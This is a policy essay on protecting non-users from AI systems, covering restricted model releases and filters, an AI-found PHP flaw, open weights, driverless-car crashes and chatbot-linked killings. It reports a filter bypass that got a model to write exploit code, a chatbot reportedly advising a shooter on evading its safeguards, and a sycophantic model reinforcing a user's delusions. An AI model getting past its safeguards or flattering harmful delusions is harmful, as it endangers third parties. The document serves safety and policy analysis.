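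The developer has no duty to carry out this assessment, even though it knows more than any customer about how its system fails. A housing agency knows who its applicants are but may not know that the system makes more mistakes in Bengali. Article 27 partly solves this by letting an organisation rely, in similar cases, on an assessment the developer has already made. A developer that had estimated the harm to each group of non-users before release could give the same assessment to every public agency that bought the system.

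## Choosing release terms that protect non-users

A developer that knows which groups its system could harm can often protect them without cancelling the release. The developer of the office agent could keep it in-house, sell it only to companies it has checked, or sell it to anyone but block it from cancelling care visits. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much they reduce the risk to non-users.

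| Release terms | Effect on non-users | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the system | No customer can harm them with it, though a thief or the developer's own staff still could | Users lose all the benefits, and so do non-users who would have gained |
| Give defenders access first | Defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool | Everyone else waits, and organisations outside the programme may stay exposed |
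| Restrict by user or task | The riskiest customers or uses disappear | Honest people who fail the vetting or need the blocked task |
| Release in stages | Fewer people face the risk while the developer learns | Later customers wait, and non-users near the first customers bear the risk of the trial |
| Release to all with filters | Filters stop most of the misuse the developer foresaw | Users whose harmless requests the filter blocks, and the targets of anyone who gets past it |
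| Publish the weights | Only the safeguards that nobody bothers to remove still protect them | Non-users lose the protection of monitoring, bans and recall |

The order doesn't hold for every system. If a model is good at finding security flaws, withholding it also stops software makers from using it to fix those flaws.

When the harm is concentrated in one task, restricting that task can prevent it with little loss to users. If both of the deaths the office agent causes each year occur among the 20,000 patients who need insulin visits, blocking it from cancelling those visits would prevent both. Users would lose very little, although people would then cancel the visits themselves and make some mistakes.

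A staged release limits harm but reveals little about rare accidents. If the developer starts with 1% of its eventual customers for a year, those customers' agents would have 2 million contacts with non-users. At the central estimate, the expected number of serious harms would be 0.2, with about an 82% chance of none.

Near misses are more informative. The same 2 million contacts would produce about 200 dangerous mistakes. Safeguards would let 2 of them through at a 1% miss rate and 10 at a 5% miss rate. Someone has to check the agent's work to count the mistakes.

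### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anyone with a bank account or a medical record could be harmed if criminals had such a tool.

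Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and announced about 150 new members.

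Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Sceptics had suspected that Mythos's abilities were exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on several tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. Some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

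The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so Epoch AI couldn't rule out that older models would have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

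This pattern supports restricting access, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can fix many flaws without one. Exploits do help defenders confirm which flaws are real. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

### Filters on the public version

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company moved quickly from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters.

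Fable 5's filters are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a request involves hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, an older model answers it. The filters also look for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers, since someone could release the copy without safeguards. Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a filter, and accepted that some of those requests would be harmless. A biologist with an innocent question therefore gets a weaker answer to make non-users safer. This is unusual, since non-users typically bear the harms of a product's convenience.

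Outside testers found no universal way around the filters in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Then researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June.

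Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass probably added little risk. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Suspending the models also harmed non-users, because defenders lost Mythos 5. For example, patients don't benefit if the company that secures their hospital's software has to stop looking for flaws. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad.

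The split between a public model and a restricted one has lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the September versions, and in October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

### Organisations outside the programme

An opinion piece in Brainz Magazine complains that this kind of programme protects a narrow set of critical institutions and leaves out millions of small businesses, schools and local governments. A natural reply, made in the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, is that giving access to the people who maintain widely shared software makes everyone who uses that software safer. For example, a school doesn't need access to Mythos itself if the makers of its web browser have already used it.

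The reply holds for shared software only if the maintainers can fix what they find and the school installs the fix. It does nothing for a program that a town wrote for itself. Forrester's *Project Glasswing* predicted that the small volunteer teams behind much open-source software would become the bottleneck.

Events in October 2026 gave some support to that prediction. PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, one of its developers noticed signs of a problem in how the language handles memory. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody then knew how to exploit the problem, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The security team made decisions by consensus, and its work stalled for months.

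PHP had access to advanced AI. Earlier in 2026, its foundation had worked with a partner to scan the language with Mythos. On 30 July, the security firm Calif began another audit as part of an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying flaw, and Calif showed that the flaw could let a stranger run code on a server. The foundation made a fix its top priority but didn't release one until 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

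That is longer than the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. A maintainer who found an equally awkward flaw on 7 April would have finished fixing it on 17 June, eight days after the public release. The head start alone was too short for a flaw like this one, so Fable 5's filters mattered a great deal.

The delay gave details of the flaws time to leak. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and another company shipped the fix to its own customers early, where attackers could study it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Attackers had already begun trying to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Mass attacks began soon after the patch.

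Site owners who had never used an AI model had to patch at once, shut down or stay exposed. Hundreds of sites went offline. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services down and warned that its wikis might fail too. Most visitors had no way to tell which sites were safe. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the patch. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running PHP versions too old to get one.

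The known damage was much smaller than people feared. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that by 29 October one monitoring firm had seen at least six successful attacks, and another had reported a breach of servers affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* that attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body. Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the industry largely averted a wave of mass hacking, while Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The low count doesn't settle that question, because the rush to patch may have prevented more attacks, and data thefts often take months to be discovered.

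The flaws were more than a decade old, so non-users are probably better off because the audits found them. But fixing them took months, compared with days to find them. The PHP Foundation says its funding let several people work on the fix full time. Anthropic's $100 million in credits was 25 times its cash donation to open-source security, and the PHP case suggests that maintainers needed a larger share in money and staff. The work also continued after October, and the November fixes included one for a hole that the October patch had not fully closed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

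### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in a day because it ran on servers the company controlled. A developer that publishes weights can't recall them, watch for misuse or ban a fraudster, and users can remove the filters or train the model to ignore its safety training.

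Publication also helps people left out of a restricted programme. A town can check its own software with an open model without asking permission, and no company can later take the model away. Epoch AI cites a start-up's finding that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but attackers can use the same models.

Since safeguards may not survive, a developer has to judge how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared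 with existing open models, the trained model may have been slightly better at biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This was a much better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But it covered only two fields, and neither includes the fraud, stalking and harassment that individual non-users are more likely to suffer. The weights will also stay available as training methods improve, so the developer needs a safety margin for what people will be able to do with them later.

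Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may protect people for longer than a filter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained this way resisted retraining on dangerous biology far better than models with other safeguards. They could still use such information if somebody supplied it. The method wouldn't help with a voice cloner, because fraudsters want the same capability the product is meant to provide.

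Some AI laws now cover open releases as well as closed ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies when a large developer releases a model for others to copy or modify. The EU's AI Act exempts free open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk. Regulators can fine developers under these laws but can't recover the released weights. Comparisons between models also became more important in 2026. When Anthropic checked the flaws in Amazon's report, the weaker models that could find them included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. That makes it easier for the next developer to argue that its own weights add little risk.

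### Duties after release

A developer that keeps control of its system can still correct it after release, but only if the developer learns about the harm. Non-users should be able to complain without having an account or proving which product caused the harm. A patient whose appointment is cancelled can't tell whether a person or an AI agent cancelled it, but the developer can search its logs for the appointment.

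Companies have put more effort into hearing from experts. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a reporting programme for security researchers and began setting up a team to monitor important channels around the clock. Both deal with techniques for getting past its filters, which the patient would not have to report. The EU's Digital Services Act is a better model because it requires websites that host other people's content to let anyone report illegal material, whether or not they are a customer.

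A channel that lets anyone report a problem needs staff to review the reports. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision. A company whose agent deals with 100 million people should expect far more complaints than PHP received, many of them about someone else's product.

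The developer should also decide before release what would make it withdraw the system or switch off a task. If the trigger is any death, an agent that causes an average of 2 deaths a year would have about an 86% chance of reaching it in the first year, so its developer might as well block the dangerous task from the start.

A rule based on complaints can take effect earlier. At full scale, about 200 dangerous mistakes a year get past the office agent's safeguards. If a quarter of these lead to valid complaints, the developer receives about 4 a month. If the safeguards missed 5% of mistakes instead of 1%, it would receive about 21. A rule to suspend the affected task after 12 valid complaints in a month would rarely be triggered by chance while the miss rate stayed at 1%, and would very probably detect the change within the first month.

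Published triggers of this kind are hard to find. After the June suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. For the worst cases, the company promises to start countermeasures immediately. But all four scores measure how useful and accessible a bypass is to attackers, so one that had already hurt a thousand people would not score higher because of that harm. OpenAI records conditions that would invalidate a decision to deploy. If it published them with numerical thresholds, outsiders could tell when it should reconsider.

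People also need to know when an AI agent's mistake has affected them. European data protection law already requires that they be told in some cases. If a landlord's AI agent sends a tenant's new address to her violent ex-husband, the landlord must normally tell her without undue delay. The same law may not help a patient whose visit an agent cancelled by mistake, since nobody leaked her data. The developer could require, as a condition of sale, that customers who discover such a mistake tell the person it affected.

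All of these terms depend on records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. Deletion protects users' privacy, but a victim who takes six weeks to work out what happened may find that the records needed to check are gone. The office agent's developer could delete most of its logs after 30 days but keep for a year a short record of each message the agent sends to a non-user and each booking it cancels.

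## Self-driving cars and the people around them

Driverless cars provide better evidence about harm to non-users than any other AI system. A driverless car company knows how many miles its cars have driven, and US rules require it to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury, whereas the developer of an office agent can only estimate how many non-users its product has hurt.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

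On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

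The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Over the next few seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

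The software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the car could not avoid her, and it hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had good reason to expect such lapses. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars. In autumn 2017, it also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars.

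The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the emergency braking switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system may have performed worse on the road.

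Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, which is about one death for every 90 million miles driven. Half a million miles without a death was therefore almost no evidence that the car was as safe as a human driver. The operators' experience was more informative, because they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

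The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, which included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

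Uber later put a second operator back in each car and removed the braking delay. In a simulation of the crash, its revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and drove off. She landed in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started again with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 mph and left her with traumatic injuries, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car was pulling over to get out of traffic.

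Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next morning. It already had video of the car dragging the woman, but the DMV said that Cruise left that part out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to play the full video to regulators, though connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reports the firm's finding that Cruise never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise showed journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver. Even by the law firm's account, a regulator with a bad connection would not have learned that the car had dragged anyone.

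For three weeks, Cruise's cars kept driving with software that could have done the same thing again. On 24 October, California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) immediately ended its driverless service in the state. Cruise also lost its permit to test cars without a human operator, according to a background paper from the California Assembly. It then stopped driverless rides everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, according to Michigan Public (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

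Cruise faced serious consequences, but the injured woman had no control over whether it would. She could hardly have reported what the software did while she was under the car. Cruise had the evidence, and other pedestrians depended on the company to share it.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the crashes on those miles with what it would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

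| Crashes that injured someone | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo's researchers left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They counted a crash if it injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. Counting only injured passengers could have shown an improvement while injuries to pedestrians got worse.

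Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human rate to compensate. The adjusted rate was 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

The researchers could not adjust for time of day, and their human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Pedestrians encounter both, so the average is a sensible baseline for their overall risk. But the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims for human drivers in recent car models, and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo.

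Waymo's estimate that it avoided 841 injury crashes also assumes that every mile replaced a mile of human driving. Some probably didn't, because the cars drive empty between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. An extra Waymo mile adds risk for everyone nearby, though less than a fifth as much as a human-driven mile. At these rates, Waymo reduces total injury crashes as long as at least 18% of its miles replace human driving, which seems very likely.

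The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes how the institute compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not they injured anyone, so its 68% reduction isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%.

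Austin was an exception. The institute found that Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers there, while Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both can be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash. But someone who looked only at the overall reduction would have missed a bad result for people in Austin.

There is much less evidence about deaths. At the human average of one death per 90 million miles, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. That average includes freeways and country roads, so it is a rough guide to city streets. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58, which makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Even if nobody had died, cars exactly as deadly as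 human drivers would have about a 5% chance of the same record.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. In one, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and that there had been no collision. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

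The DMV was responding to repeated safety problems. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had stopped driving on freeways and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The November incidents showed that Waymo's corrective measures hadn't solved the problem. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state.

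The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction in injuries, because Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways. The company has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and nobody can use the city figures to show that its cars are safe on freeways. The DMV also let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where the evidence is good.

Three cars drove through the same closure without injuring anyone. That is weak reassurance for the people working behind the cones, who rely on drivers to obey closures. Human drivers enter construction zones too, but one driver's mistake doesn't make other drivers likely to repeat it. Every Waymo running the same software may repeat an error until the company corrects it. However, a successful correction can reach the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers.

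### Fewer victims, but different ones

Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people a year in some city, and driverless cars doing the same driving would injure 18. It is tempting to assume that those 18 would have been injured anyway. But software makes different mistakes from people, so suppose human drivers would never have hurt 10 of them:

100 − 92 people spared + 10 people newly injured = 18

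The woman in San Francisco suffered at least one injury of this new kind when the car pulled over with her underneath, which few human drivers would have done. A human driver might also have hit her, since she landed directly in front of the car. Waymo's record also suggests a change in the pattern of harm. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo still had fewer of them than human drivers would have had, and the totals don't show which vehicle hit the other.

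If only the total matters, replacing 92 victims with 10 is an improvement. It is also easy to defend to people who didn't know beforehand which group they would be in, because everyone's chance of injury fell. A pedestrian injured by a driverless car has a claim to compensation and an explanation, but she can't say that allowing the cars raised her chance of injury.

Driverless cars might increase the risk to road workers even if they reduce injuries across a city. Suppose the city has 1,000 road workers, of whom human drivers injure 1 a year and driverless cars would injure 5. Each worker's risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, even though total injuries in the city fall from 100 to 18. Keeping the cars away from construction sites would protect the workers and preserve nearly all of the benefit. No published figures show whether Waymo has raised road workers' risk, which is a reason to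 collect such figures.

A company could object that anyone can find a group that is worse off by defining it narrowly enough. After a crash, for example, the group could be "people crossing Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m." The objection is fair, and it is a reason to use groups that a regulator can identify and protect in advance, such as road workers or wheelchair users.

The new injuries also don't justify waiting until the software is perfect. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In the example, a year's delay would leave 82 more people injured.

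American regulators faced a similar problem with airbags, which saved thousands of people in the 1990s but killed more than a hundred, many of them children. Regulators kept airbags but tried to reduce these deaths by allowing manufacturers to fit less forceful ones and warning parents to put children in the back seat.

### Whether other road users are test subjects

Critics often describe people near self-driving cars as unconsenting test subjects. That was a reasonable description of Herzberg, since Uber was testing unfinished software on the road to find its faults. Today the main example is Tesla, whose customers use driver-assistance software that can steer, brake and change lanes but requires the driver to keep watching.

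Tesla began giving its "Full Self-Driving" software to selected customers in October 2020. It called the software a beta, or unfinished version, and warned drivers that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Drivers who read the warning could decline to use the software, but a cyclist in the next lane could not opt out of the risk. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software might roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In October 2024 federal regulators opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

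In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's older system, ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked SUV. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In 2025 a jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

The standard reply to the critics is that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. A 17-year-old driving alone for the first time is also learning on public roads without their consent. Lack of consent is therefore not enough to rule out self-driving cars, since it would rule out ordinary driving too. The reply is especially strong for Waymo on city streets, where replacing a human driver appears to make pedestrians much safer.

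The safety evidence is weaker for Tesla's supervised software, because a low crash rate might be due to good software or to drivers who catch its mistakes. To know whether the software makes pedestrians safer, researchers would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads with and without it. The software could improve while drivers pay less attention, leaving pedestrians no better off. The NTSB calls this loss of attention automation complacency and regards the Uber operator's long distraction as a typical effect of it.

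The comparison with a new driver also leaves out the conditions society places on new drivers. The 17-year-old has passed a test and can lose her licence. When Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or show how they would keep an operator's attention on the road. California requires permits for driverless cars, but not for a Tesla with a supervising driver.

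A self-driving car that records data for its manufacturer is no more likely to hit pedestrians than the same car with recording switched off, so calling them test subjects doesn't mean they are in more danger. But road testing should have a limit on risk, an independent reviewer and a rule for stopping, as a well-run experiment does. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before the state grants a permit.

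That would give pedestrians some protection without asking each of them for consent. California has since gone further for cars already in service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and allow local officials to order driverless cars out of an emergency zone.

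### Data about passers-by

A driverless car also collects information about the people it passes. Sella-Villa (2026), in *The Third-Party Privacy Problem*, gives the example of someone standing on a street corner as a robotaxi drives by. The car identifies her as a person, tracks her movements, detects that she is on the pavement and stores some of the data, which the company may later use to train other cars. Sella-Villa applies the term "third-party privacy problem" to any technology that collects personal data from people who are neither its users nor direct participants in the service.

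Self-driving cars record the people around them partly to keep those people safe, since a car that can't tell a person from a mailbox is dangerous. The case for keeping the recordings after the car has passed is weaker. They can be used for purposes unrelated to avoiding a collision, and police in Los Angeles have already published crime footage from a Waymo. A passenger can read the privacy policy and choose another taxi, but a passer-by would have to stay off the street to avoid being recorded.

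European privacy law is among the strictest in the world, but it doesn't reliably protect passers-by whom self-driving cars record. It covers data about an "identified or identifiable" person, and a company may argue that it recorded only an anonymous pedestrian. Sella-Villa points out that such data can still reveal which groups of people use a place, and others can then make decisions affecting those groups without identifying anyone. The EU's AI Act treats vehicle safety systems as high-risk and may add requirements for how companies handle their data, but Sella-Villa finds that it also protects passers-by inadequately.

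Deleting all footage immediately would destroy evidence of crashes. Regulators understood what had happened to the woman in San Francisco, and the NTSB could reconstruct Herzberg's death, because the cars had recorded both events. Removing details about people from training data can also make the safety software worse. A company could keep recordings of crashes and near misses, delete most other footage within days, and blur faces in any footage it keeps for training unless it can show that blurring makes the cars less safe.

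## Chatbots, image generators and agents that harmed outsiders

Developers of chatbots and agents publish nothing comparable to Waymo's count of injuries per million miles, such as the number of people their users attack per billion conversations. Most public information about these harms comes from lawsuits, regulators and the companies' own disclosures, and much of it consists of allegations in undecided cases.

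### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut house they shared, and then killed himself. For months he had been talking to ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Adams took no part in the conversations, so she couldn't correct or flag a bad answer.

In December 2025, Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court and her son's estate sued it in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes the claims, which are allegations rather than court findings. The bank that acts as Adams's executor alleges that ChatGPT accepted every delusion her son offered and built it into a world of conspiracies against him. His own estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him.

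OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because it overlapped with his mother's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging violence towards others is a different question from whether it caused her son's suicide by encouraging self-harm. Both estates also claim that OpenAI failed to warn of the product's dangers, and those claims depend on which risks it knew about. OpenAI could have known that ChatGPT endangered users like Soelberg without knowing that it endangered their families. The ruling lets the two cases run side by side, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains, but it doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable for either death.

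A developer's estimates should also separate harm to users from harm to other people. Tests of how a chatbot answers suicidal users reveal little about what a paranoid user might do to his mother. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of planning suicide. It did not estimate how many other people those users might hurt.

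OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, mainly covered hacking, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, found that the new version agreed with users far too readily, and withdrew the update within days. The company later admitted that its release checks didn't specifically test for this tendency, known as sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it. Users' approval can't show that a model is safe for other people, because a man who thinks his mother is spying on him may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with him.

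By May 2025, OpenAI knew that excessive agreement could be dangerous, although it had publicly discussed mainly the danger to users. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Soelberg's estate alleges that OpenAI also rushed or ignored its safety procedures before launching GPT-4o.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

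OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier. Its automated systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Staff discussed calling the police and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the shooting.

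The two sides agree that OpenAI banned her and didn't tell the police. They disagree about most of the rest:

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided not to tell the police? | Investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them | The head of that team had no part in the decision, and public relations played no role |
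| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It helped her, and updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get | It refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times |
| Did OpenAI have to act? | It was negligent and aided the shooter | The law did not require it to alert the police |

The 1,800 refusals suggest that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked, but the figure doesn't show how many dangerous questions it answered. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. The refusals also gave OpenAI many chances to notice her.

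Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has since become a plaintiff too.

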